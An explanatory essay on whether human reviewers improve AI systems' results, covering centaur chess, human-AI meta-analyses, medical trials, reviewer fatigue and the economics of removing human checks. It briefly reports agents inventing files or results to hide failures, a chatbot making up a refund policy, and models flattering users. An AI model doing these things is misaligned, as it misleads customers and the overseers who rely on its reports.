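Even when an AI system makes fewer mistakes than a person, the two together might make fewer still if the person catches errors that the AI misses. People often assume that a human reviewer does this. Testing that assumption requires comparing the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Many studies leave out the AI alone, so they can show that AI helps people but not that a person improves the AI's results.

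### How long did people help chess engines?

People once played better with chess programs than the programs did alone, even when the programs could already beat them. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Between 2005 and 2008, a series of "freestyle" tournaments let players use any help they liked, and a player who worked with programs became known as a centaur.

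Two amateurs won the first of these tournaments. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they used three computers and four engines, and in the final beat a Russian grandmaster who also had computers and a strong colleague. The result seemed to show that skill with engines could matter more than skill at chess. In *When Humans Add Negative Value*, however, the usability consultant Nielsen (2025) reports that the amateurs simply played whatever the computer recommended. But someone still had to choose a move when the four engines disagreed.

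Centaurs may not have been better than engines even then. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, used a 2013 engine to judge 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched that engine's top-rated move. But when Regan ranked the performances by average error size, engines alone took slightly more than half of the top places. Centaurs may have found the best move more often but also made worse mistakes.

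In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written about freestyle chess as a model for future work, listed four things a person could add to a chess engine's play. The person could steer the engine towards promising moves, notice where engines disagreed and have them search deeper, manage the clock, and prepare traps for a known opponent. Cowen thought most of these were becoming harder to exploit as engines improved. When engines had obvious weaknesses, a player could learn that one was poor in blocked positions and another good in endgames. As they all approached perfect play, it became harder to know which to trust.

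Whether a person helped also depended on how much time the players had. In 2013, some players thought a person no longer added anything in a 90-minute game but still did with a day for each move.

In the 2014 Freestyle Battle, a chess tournament, centaurs (people playing with engine help) faced unaided engines, with 90 minutes per player plus 15 seconds a move. Nickel (2014), the tournament's director, reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that after 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against the engines, lost 13 and drawn 59. If the two sides had been equally strong, a gap at least that wide would still have appeared about one time in ten. The centaurs' lead came almost entirely from games they played as White, moving first. They scored about 65% with White and 45% with Black, a difference Nickel attributed to better use of the opening. One private engine on powerful hardware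 won four games against centaurs, lost four and drew 22.

Intagrand, a centaur team (humans playing with engines), won the 2014 Freestyle Battle with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). But only two of the 30 entrants relied entirely on engines, so a centaur would probably have won even if the humans added nothing. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine finished first and the best centaur came third.

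People kept an advantage for longer in correspondence chess, where players may use engines and can think about a move for days. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning one game with a rook move that led to an endgame too far ahead for the engines of the time to evaluate. Such wins became rare once neural-network engines arrived. In the world championship final that began in 2020, Edwards spent 37 moves manoeuvring an opponent into advancing a single pawn. The rest of the plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let the opponent claim a draw, so Edwards had to give it up.

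Edwards won that championship with two wins and 14 draws. One win followed a clerical error, and the other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly every game. Leaving aside those two opponents' mishaps, the 120 games Edwards didn't play in produced one ordinary win, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). The next final had 55 draws and no wins by late November 2023, and the December wins came after one of the players died, according to participants in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a forum thread started by Jouni (2023).

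These draws show that a skilled person with an engine can rarely beat another person with an engine, but not that either would do worse than an engine alone, because two nearly perfect players should also draw. A recent match between human-engine teams and engines alone, with equal hardware and plenty of time, would be better evidence. Still, if people can add anything at this level, it is now too little to win games.

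In *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), the writer Gwern Branwen is quoted as estimating that centaurs, or human-AI teams, were useful for "barely a decade" in chess and for a year at most in Go. A commenter objected that games with complete information and a limited set of moves are a poor guide to other work. Branwen replied that people had been happy to generalise from chess while the centaurs were winning. The objection is still a good one, because a clerk may know something about a customer that the company never recorded, whereas both chess players can see the whole board.

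### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they used a standardised difference called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

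g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. A g of 0.5 means that the combination scored half a standard deviation higher, which statisticians usually call a medium effect.

On average, combinations of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

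The average combines two very different groups of results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, much as a clerk does when approving a refund.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone, but when they created something, such as text or an image, it did 0.19 better. That gain could be due to chance, as there were only 34 results for creative tasks, though the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in.

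These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies and found much the same pattern.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
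| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The later analysis drew on 420 papers and 1,955 results, but fewer than a tenth of those results included the AI alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. They also accepted only peer-reviewed studies, so many of the experiments must have used models well behind those of late 2026. Better models should make the AI the stronger partner more often, and in the earlier analysis, adding a person made results worse in those cases.

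Both analyses may slightly exaggerate the loss because they compare the combination with whichever scored higher, the person or the AI, and that score may be partly luck. Even if the two were equally good, chance could put one ahead in the experiment, and the combination would have to beat that higher score. This can't easily explain a loss as large as 0.54, but it could account for part of the average loss.

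The advantage in creative work may also be temporary. In the 2026 analysis, AI outperformed people by a wide margin on decisions, but the two were about equal on creative tasks. People may therefore help with creative work partly because AI has not yet overtaken them there, in which case the gain should shrink as models get better at writing and design. The gain could last much longer if people help because they only discover what they want as they work.

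### Doctors with and without a model

Medicine is a good test because the experts are highly trained and mistakes are serious. Nielsen describes a 2024 study at the University of Virginia in which one group of doctors diagnosed difficult cases with ChatGPT and another with conventional resources. Both groups scored about 76%, while ChatGPT alone scored more than 92%.

The doctors with ChatGPT could therefore have scored 16 points higher, but they gained almost nothing from using it. Some probably kept their own diagnosis after seeing a better one. Others may have asked ChatGPT less useful questions than the researchers did when they tested it alone. The doctors also worked from written cases, in which somebody had already gathered the relevant facts. That favours the model, since much of a doctor's skill lies in examining the patient and deciding what to ask.

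In a 2025 Stanford study of treatment decisions, by contrast, a chatbot alone did better than doctors who could only search the internet, and doctors with the chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone. Nielsen infers that the doctors' best strategy was to accept the chatbot's advice. That doesn't follow from equal scores, because the doctors could have corrected some of its mistakes and introduced a similar number of their own. If so, keeping only the corrections would make the team better than the chatbot alone.

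The effect of AI also varies greatly between doctors. In a 2024 analysis of radiologists, AI made some more accurate and others less accurate, and inexperienced radiologists did not reliably benefit. So even if the average effect is zero, some reviewers could be worth keeping.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI took over part of the work of breast screening instead of advising on all of it. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned women either to this double reading or to a system in which software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

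Standard double reading of 1,000 mammograms takes 2,000 readings. If the software sends 900 of the mammograms to one radiologist and the other 100 to two, the total falls to 1,100, a reduction of 45%. In the trial, radiologists did far fewer readings for the AI-supported group and found more cancers.

The MASAI trial is strong evidence that software can replace much of the second human reading. We can't tell from it whether the remaining radiologist improves on the software, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. A hospital could reasonably use the trial to justify going from two readers to one, but it would need a different trial to justify removing the remaining radiologist.

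### Why a reviewer can make things worse

A reviewer can fail in two ways, by accepting a wrong output or by overruling a right one. The estimate of what a clerk's check is worth, in the discussion of copilots as hybrids, counted only the errors that the clerk catches. A fuller version also subtracts the ones the clerk creates:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × s

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy alone, *c* is the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *s* is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer spoils. The table shows the results for a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong outputs and spoils only 5% of the right ones.

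| AI alone | Gain from corrections | Loss from spoiled outputs | AI with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 points | 3.5 points | 81.5% |
| 80% | 10 points | 4 points | 86% |
| 90% | 5 points | 4.5 points | 90.5% |
| 98% | 1 point | 4.9 points | 94.1% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but goes from being very useful to doing harm, because as the AI improves there are fewer errors to correct and more right outputs to spoil. To break even with an AI that is 90% accurate, a reviewer must be nine times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. At 98%, the reviewer must be 49 times as likely.

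Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two experiments that used the same design and equally accurate AI, but different tasks. The experiments show how much the result depends on a person's ability to tell right AI outputs from wrong ones.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

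If the people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of them would have been right on 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds, so both pairs could have done much better than the AI alone. The people classifying birds achieved most of that possible improvement, while the people judging hotel reviews scored lower than if they had accepted every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, though neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

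### When can a weaker judge still help?

A weaker judge can improve a stronger one's results only if it is right in some cases where the stronger one is wrong and somebody recognises those cases.

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, separated these conditions by simulating chess teams. Each team paired Maia, a program that imitates a strong amateur, with Leela, an engine that learned only by playing against itself. When the two recommended different moves, a third program, the manager, chose which to play. Each team played 1,000 games against another engine and scored one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

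In the first test, Maia and Leela were about equally strong, averaging 0.40 and 0.35 points per game. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team averaged up to 0.50. A manager that had learned only which member to trust in which positions, without seeing the members' recommended moves, averaged 0.54. An "oracle" that could look ahead using copies of the players and their opponent, which no real manager could do, averaged 0.80.

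They then replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions. Realistic managers still made the team better than Leela alone when the gap in strength between Leela and Maia was modest, but not when it was larger. Even then, the oracle found positions where Maia's move was better. The oracle chose Maia only occasionally, which suggests that a few important decisions accounted for most of the benefit.

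So a much weaker partner can still have something to contribute long after people have stopped being able to tell when to listen to it. Simulated players don't argue or explain themselves, whereas real people might work out through discussion when to listen to the weaker partner, at least some of the time. But the result fits what happened to centaurs, who lost their advantage as the engines' weaknesses became harder to see.

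A person is more likely to improve the result when something other than their general judgment shows which of the AI's decisions to overrule. For example, a clerk reviewing a claim for a broken kettle might phone the courier and learn that it arrived intact. The clerk then knows something the AI doesn't, and needn't be better than the AI at assessing claims. Rereading the information the AI already had would not give the clerk this advantage.

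Dividing the work in advance can also avoid the problem, because nobody has to decide in each case whether to trust the person or the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Their analysis compared different experiments, so it can't show that the division of labour caused the improvement. In 2024 they had found only three experiments that assigned the parts beforehand, too few to establish a benefit.

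Accuracy is also the wrong measure when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, one of which would delete a company's records. A reviewer who blocks that command and 20 harmless ones lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 98%, but the company would accept 20 short delays to keep its records. This is a strong argument for human approval of dangerous actions, even by people who are worse than the AI on average. But the reviewer has to notice the dangerous command, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do.

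### What happens to reviewers over time

Most of the experiments above last about an hour, but an approver may do the job for years. That leaves time for the loss of practice described in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) to build up. An AI that fails less often makes this loss worse, because the reviewer has fewer errors to practise on and the remaining ones are likely to be unusual.

Reviewers also develop shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer was correct. Experienced programmers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed the tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault, which is when the company most needs the reviewer.

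People who see the AI's answer before forming their own tend to settle on something close to it, an effect known as anchoring. Their opinion then adds little because it is more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes.

Approval fatigue reduces attention further, as the falling refusal rate in Anthropic's test showed. In the formula, c and s are both zero for a reviewer who approves everything. The results are then the same as the AI's alone, so a company that tracks only accuracy would not notice that its human check had stopped working.

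In a 2025 study, researchers looked for lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors performing colonoscopies in Poland. They compared examinations done without AI before and after the doctors' clinics introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The doctors found adenomas, which can develop into cancer, in a smaller share of these patients after the introduction. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so changes in who received an unassisted examination could explain some of the decline. If the loss of skill is real, it matters most when the system is unavailable or misses something.

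### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these problems into one argument. Reliable oversight of an agent requires attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the task, and they argue that extended use of AI weakens all three or, in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper with no new experiments, and the evidence is much better for some steps of the argument than for others.

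| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents produce more material than a person can properly review | Studies of how agents work and reports from their users |
| People accept automated outputs too readily | Experiments, many of them on earlier kinds of software |
| Extended use of AI weakens the skills that review requires | Early studies, mostly of how people perform without AI |
| Systems that learn from careless approvals encourage more of them | No direct measurement of the whole process |

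The third step is less secure than it looks because the colonoscopy study measured how well doctors find growths by themselves, not how well they notice the AI's mistakes. The two skills surely overlap, but a person could lose some of one and keep most of the other. For example, a programmer who has become slow at writing code might have become better at reading it. A direct test would plant errors for reviewers to find over many months and compare how many they catch with how many are caught by people who still do the work themselves.

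The last step is a feedback loop, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential". Developers often train models on human approval. If tired users approve confident summaries without reading them, training could reward the model for producing more of them, which would make careful review even harder. Some evidence supports parts of this. People tend to prefer models that agree with them, and some agents have invented files or results to hide failures. But nobody has yet shown that approvals from tired reviewers cause a working system to change in this way.

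Mitchell and colleagues argue that following an agent through a long plan while it is acting is much harder than reading a search result, so people may not adapt to it as they learned to judge search results. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, since an explanation can be wrong and can persuade people to accept a bad output.

Another objection is that better-aligned systems will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reject this because, they argue, it relies on advances that nobody has demonstrated. Chess gives the objection some support, since engines became so reliable that nobody needs a person to check their moves. But chess has a clear definition of winning. An AI agent handling a shop's refunds could become extremely good at following the shop's instructions and still need someone to notice that the instructions were unfair.

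Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies. A reviewer could record a decision before seeing the AI's, which prevents anchoring. Software could group related actions so that the reviewer judges a finished piece of work instead of each action separately, and could automatically check anything that doesn't require judgment. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also ensure that the person who approves an output doesn't benefit from approving it.

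These remedies affect different terms in the formula. Breaks and rotation should help reviewers catch more errors. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer makes their mistakes more independent of the AI's, but it could lead them to defend a wrong answer and overrule a right one. A company would need to measure both effects to know whether the change had helped.

Planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, measures the first effect well. But if the company planted only errors, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score, so it should also include outputs it knows are right. It should also vary the errors, because reviewers may learn to recognise the planted ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

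The remedies also slow people down, and early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI. A company that adds these checks may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

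## Does competition force the person out?

A company that keeps a person checking its AI system has to pay that person and wait for each decision. A rival that drops the check and gets nearly as good results can charge less and deliver sooner. This pressure is probably strong enough to end human approval of routine actions whose errors are rare and cost little. It is weaker where mistakes are costly. It can also lead companies to remove people too early.

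### Why a fixed human step costs more as AI improves

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the best-known case that companies will remove people. The essay compares tool AIs, which only supply information or advice, with agent AIs, which also act. Gwern argues that agents are worth more because customers want results. For example, someone who asks a map app for directions would usually prefer to be driven there.

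Agents can also be much faster. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a process that stays slow limits the speed of the whole. In Gwern's example, a person overseeing a share-trading program accounts for half the time needed for each decision. Even infinitely fast software would then only double the system's speed, and a firm without an overseer could trade long before that system did.

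Human review adds even more time when a person approves every step. If an AI system does a task in ten one-minute steps and a person takes five minutes to approve each one, the approvals add 50 minutes to a 10-minute task.

| | With approvals | Without approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| AI ten times as fast | 51 minutes | 1 minute |

The faster AI saves only nine minutes if the approvals stay. Removing them makes the original system six times as fast and the improved one 51 times as fast. As with the copilot and agent compared earlier, keeping the person holds the system back more each time the AI improves.

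Human review limits how much AI can speed up work. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval test about 100 times faster than experts. But *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that when an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures, GPT-5 speeds up the work by only 1.12 to 1.39 times. Even if GPT-5 worked instantly and made no mistakes, review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times.

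AI companies face this pressure in their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that sessions with its Claude models spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, those sessions would finish five times as quickly. Pistillo and colleagues think holding back puts a company at the greatest disadvantage in a race where an early lead could become permanent.

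However, the approver works for only part of the delay. If the approver in the example takes four minutes to notice each request and one minute to read it, each task needs only ten minutes of the approver's labour. The approver can handle other tasks in between, so the company may complete plenty of work even though each task is slow. The delay matters much more to a share trader than to a shop paying refunds.

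The company could also replace the ten approvals with one review of the finished work. If the review takes five minutes, the task takes six minutes with the faster AI, and a person still decides whether the result goes out. This works only if the earlier steps are easy to undo and one review can catch what ten would have caught. So speed is a much stronger argument against approving every small step than against approving the final result.

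### Does an AI have to act to become capable?

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so the best possible agent should be at least as good as the best possible tool. An agent can also choose which examples to study, run experiments, and learn from the results of its actions. AlphaGo, for example, reached professional strength at the board game Go by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself.

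Records of human work also have gaps. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system trained only on their decisions has few examples of what those mistakes lead to and may do badly in unusual situations.

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) disagrees about where most of the capability comes from. A forklift makes its driver stronger without having goals of its own, and Barak thinks a language model can add intelligence to a person or an agent in the same way. Developers train such a model mainly to predict existing text, which gives it trillions of chances to learn, far more than a system would get if it had to act and wait for a reward each time.

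Barak estimates that text prediction would account for 99.9% of the computing resources in an agent built on GPT-4, and that a small amount of further training and instructions would turn the predictive model into an agent. On this view, tools and agents specialise more than they compete. Most of the intellectual capability comes from the large predictive model, which different users can adapt to their own purposes.

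The 99.9% estimate is from 2023, and developers have since put far more computing power into training models by trial and error, which favours Gwern's view. Barak doesn't claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits as agents, or that people must always stay in the loop. His reply therefore addresses the argument about intelligence but not the one about speed.

Even if Gwern is right about training, a copilot can use a model that learned by acting. A developer can let a model practise on thousands of simulated refunds, then sell it in a product that waits for a clerk's approval. Gwern's argument about intelligence gives developers a reason to train models to act, but customers need a separate reason to let those models act without approval.

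### When does a human check pay for itself?

A company that removes a useful check loses money, so competition should remove only the checks that cost more than they save. A check is worth keeping if:

p × k × H > c + (1 − p) × f × L

The left side is the average harm a review prevents, as in the earlier refund example. The right side is the cost of the review, including losses from overruling the AI when it was right. The values below are illustrative.

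| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | The AI's error rate | 5% at first |
| k | Share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches | 0.6 |
| H | Harm from an error that nobody catches | $500 |
| c | Cost of one review, including any costly delay | $3 |
| f | Share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly overrules | 0.02 |
| L | Cost of wrongly overruling one action | $50 |

With these figures, the average review prevents $15 of harm and costs about $4, so the company should keep it. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the average review prevents only $1.50 of harm at the same cost, and the company should drop it unless an uncaught error would cost more than about $1,330.

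The next table also shows what happens if the reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors, which is slightly worse than the Claude Code testers did with dangerous commands.

| AI's error rate | Share of errors caught | Harm prevented per review | Cost per review | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | $15.00 | $3.95 | $132 |
| 0.5% | 0.6 | $1.50 | $4.00 | $1,330 |
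| 5% | 0.1 | $2.50 | $3.95 | $790 |
| 0.5% | 0.1 | $0.25 | $4.00 | $7,990 |

When k is 0.1, the company saves money by dropping the review even though the AI gets one action in twenty wrong. This is because the reviewer isn't making the AI much safer, not because the AI is safe to leave alone, so the company may need a different safeguard.

The catch rate is also likely to fall as companies use more agents. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents can act faster than people can review them. The loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues describe would lower the catch rate further. If the error rate and the catch rate both fall as in the table, the value of a review drops from $15 to 25 cents. A company that overloads its reviewers can then have a good financial reason to remove them.

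Improving reviewers is not always enough to justify human review. If 0.5% of actions are wrong and each mistake costs $500, a reviewer who caught every error and never overruled a correct action would prevent an average of $2.50 of harm per review, but each review costs $3. Training and better software could keep people reviewing decisions where a mistake costs $5,000, but not those where it costs $500, unless they also made each review cheaper.

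*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a very similar rule for software that reads financial documents. The rule compares the expected loss from accepting a result without review with the cost of review plus the expected loss from errors that remain after it. So a company shouldn't use the same confidence threshold for everything. It might accept a customer's postcode at 95% confidence but have a person check a payment amount even at 99%.

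Expensive checking can also be a reason to leave out the AI instead of the person. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms, the cost of checking may limit the use of AI more than the number of errors does. Checking figures copied from a form is much quicker than copying them, so AI saves money even if someone reviews every result. But if checking a difficult judgment takes nearly as long as making it, and the firm can't skip the check, it may be cheaper to leave the whole job to a person.

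### How would a company know it can stop checking?

All these calculations depend on the AI's error rate, which the company has to estimate. Lijo notes that if reviewers carefully check n outputs and find no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. In Lijo's main example, checking costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 0.85%, so the company needs 352 clean outputs in a row before it can safely stop.

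When errors are rare but very expensive, the number of clean outputs needed becomes impractical. If an uncaught error costs $1 million and the other figures stay the same as in the first table, review pays for itself unless the error rate is below about 0.0007%. The company would need roughly 450,000 clean outputs to establish that the rate is that low. It would also need reviewers who notice nearly every error, since careless reviewers would make a dangerous system look safe.

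Few companies could run a test that large, so they either keep the person or gamble on removing them. Gwern concedes that the law, fear of rare disasters, and failures that hit many systems at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents. But Gwern expects the competitive pressure to continue, and a company under that pressure may well remove the person without running the test.

Competition can also reward a company for being wrong about the error rate. In Lijo's model, a worker who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does checks less and finishes about 12 minutes sooner, but fixing the extra errors takes longer than that, for a net loss of about 33 minutes per task. A manager who measures only how quickly people finish would still prefer this worker. These figures assume that the AI is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time and that an error the worker misses takes ten hours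 to fix.

Replacing the human reviewer with an automated one doesn't remove this problem. Lijo had an AI model check short financial briefs that another AI had drafted, each with nine figures. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo gave it a rate one-tenth as high, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs.

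### Who pays when nobody checks?

A company normally counts only the harm it will have to pay for. Suppose an error costs the company $500 and its customers another $1,500. At an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors prevents $6 of harm per case and costs about $4, so the review is worthwhile for the company and its customers combined. But the company itself saves only $1.50 per case, so it drops the reviewer.

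Lijo makes the same point about errors that slip through, noting that the one who pays for them is "often someone else". Competition makes this worse, because a company that keeps the reviewer pays the whole $4 while its customers get most of the benefit. It could charge more for safer service only if customers could tell it was safer. Otherwise a cheaper rival would take its business.

Courts can make the company pay for some of the harm. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that Air Canada had to pay a customer $880 after its chatbot invented a refund policy, although the airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot did. One payment of that size would hardly justify a human check on every conversation. If 0.5% of conversations contained an error and each error cost $880, a perfect reviewer would save an average of $4.40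 per conversation, and far less if most of the affected customers never complained.

So harm to outsiders shows that companies may remove people from the loop when it would be better for society to keep them, not that people will stay.

Fear of competitors can also lead companies to remove people from a process even when keeping them would be more profitable. Ivanova reports on an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the expected return.

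### What if the company tries to automate and fails?

Autor and Manyika (2025), an economist and a Google executive, argue in their essay *A Better Way to Think About AI* that a company takes a risk by trying full automation, because putting a person back in charge of the same system often goes badly. A tool that fails to do the whole job is usually also bad at helping a person do it.

Their main example is CheXpert, an AI tool for reading chest scans. In a 2024 study, it outperformed two-thirds of radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate on average. They often overruled confident predictions and deferred to uncertain ones. In the formula above, the first habit raises f and the second lowers k. Its developers built CheXpert to replace the radiologist's reading, so it couldn't discuss a disagreement or use the patient's history.

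Autor and Manyika also describe the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off and returned control to pilots who had little recent practice in flying by hand. They faced at least 19 warning and caution messages and put a working aircraft into a stall. The autopilot was excellent at replacing the pilots' routine work but very poor at helping them in an emergency.

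A head-up display projects flight information into the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps flying. According to Autor and Manyika, airlines have found that aircraft scrape their tails and burst their tyres less often when pilots land with these displays than when an automatic system lands the plane. A tool like this can be useful even with some faults, because the pilot is already in control if it fails, whereas an automatic system has to work almost perfectly.

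They also cite a study of 2,133 medical cases in which doctors who reviewed AI suggestions got 15 to 20% more cases right than AI alone. They attribute this result, which is much better than human-AI teams usually achieve, to a design that combined the strengths of doctors and AI. The result suggests that companies could keep people useful for longer by designing for collaboration from the start.

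In 1984, General Motors opened a highly automated factory in Saginaw, Michigan, where robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and sprayed paint on each other. GM closed it in 1992. But carmakers later used robots very successfully elsewhere, so the case is better evidence against automating too early than against automating at all.

Autor and Manyika accept this distinction. They expect AI to take over some diagnostic work and agree that nobody should want to share control with an automatic gearbox. In 2025, they thought AI would not be ready to replace experts for most of the next decade, but that forecast already looks too cautious for programming. Their argument gives companies a good reason to keep a person until an agent can do the whole job, but not after that.

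### Did companies that removed people bring them back?

Some companies have hired people again after replacing them with AI. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* that this happens often enough to have a nickname, the "AI boomerang", though nobody knows how common it is. Companies prefer to reverse such decisions quietly, so there may be many more cases than the press reports. But the press may also underreport successful replacements, because they are less surprising.

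Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the most famous example. It introduced a customer-service chatbot in 2024 and claimed it did the work of 700 people. In 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality" and promised that customers could always reach a person.

The reversal was small. Ivanova found that Klarna had two new freelance agents at the time, and the company said it was still "AI-first". By late 2025, Klarna claimed that its chatbot did the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. Fortune (2026) reports that Klarna has more than halved its workforce since 2022.

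The Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a clearer mistake. It announced plans to cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, then apologised and said the roles "were not redundant" (quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). The staff union said call numbers had been rising.

Ford is a weaker example than headlines suggest. It hired 350 experienced engineers after some of its AI quality tools disappointed. But Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that Ford hired them over three years and that some came from suppliers, so not all were returning staff. The engineers review designs, train younger colleagues and reprogram the AI tools. Ford also kept its automated inspection system, which has more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants.

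These cases suggest that managers underestimate what their staff do. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bussewitz that companies often overlook work outside the formal job description, such as sensing someone's mood or building trust within a team. A company that has never recorded this work can't include it in H, so it will underestimate what mistakes cost.

But Klarna's new staff handle customers who want to talk to a person, and Ford's work on the designs and on the AI tools themselves. Neither group was hired to approve each of the AI's actions. The rehiring is evidence that AI can't yet do everything these companies hoped, but only weak evidence that per-action approval will last.

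### How much could a whole economy gain from agents?

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies. In Tool World, AI only helps people work and do research. In Agent World, AI agents can also replace workers and researchers, and they multiply as computing power gets cheaper. In simplified form, the model calculates output like this:

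Tool World: output = K^α × (A × people)^(1 − α)

Agent World: output = K^α × (A × (people + ω × agents))^(1 − α)

K is physical capital, such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, determines how much output depends on capital. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. If there are as many agents as people and each agent does the work of five people, the economy has six times as much labour and produces about 3.2 times the output with the same capital and technology.

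Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, using different values for the uncertain quantities each time.

| | Average annual growth | Median annual growth | Average output in 2045, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is 3.55 times Tool World's. A few runs with explosive growth raise this average a lot. At the median growth rates, Agent World's output would be only about 1.65 times Tool World's. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster, because the agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

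The gap depends heavily on the assumptions. Sytsma assumes that agents are safe, that they can replace people perfectly, and that the economy adjusts without unemployment or political resistance. Tool World grows slowly partly by definition, since the human population limits its number of workers. Sytsma presents the two worlds as extremes, not forecasts. The model has only one economy, so it can show how large the reward for using agents might be, but not whether competition between countries would force anyone to pursue it.

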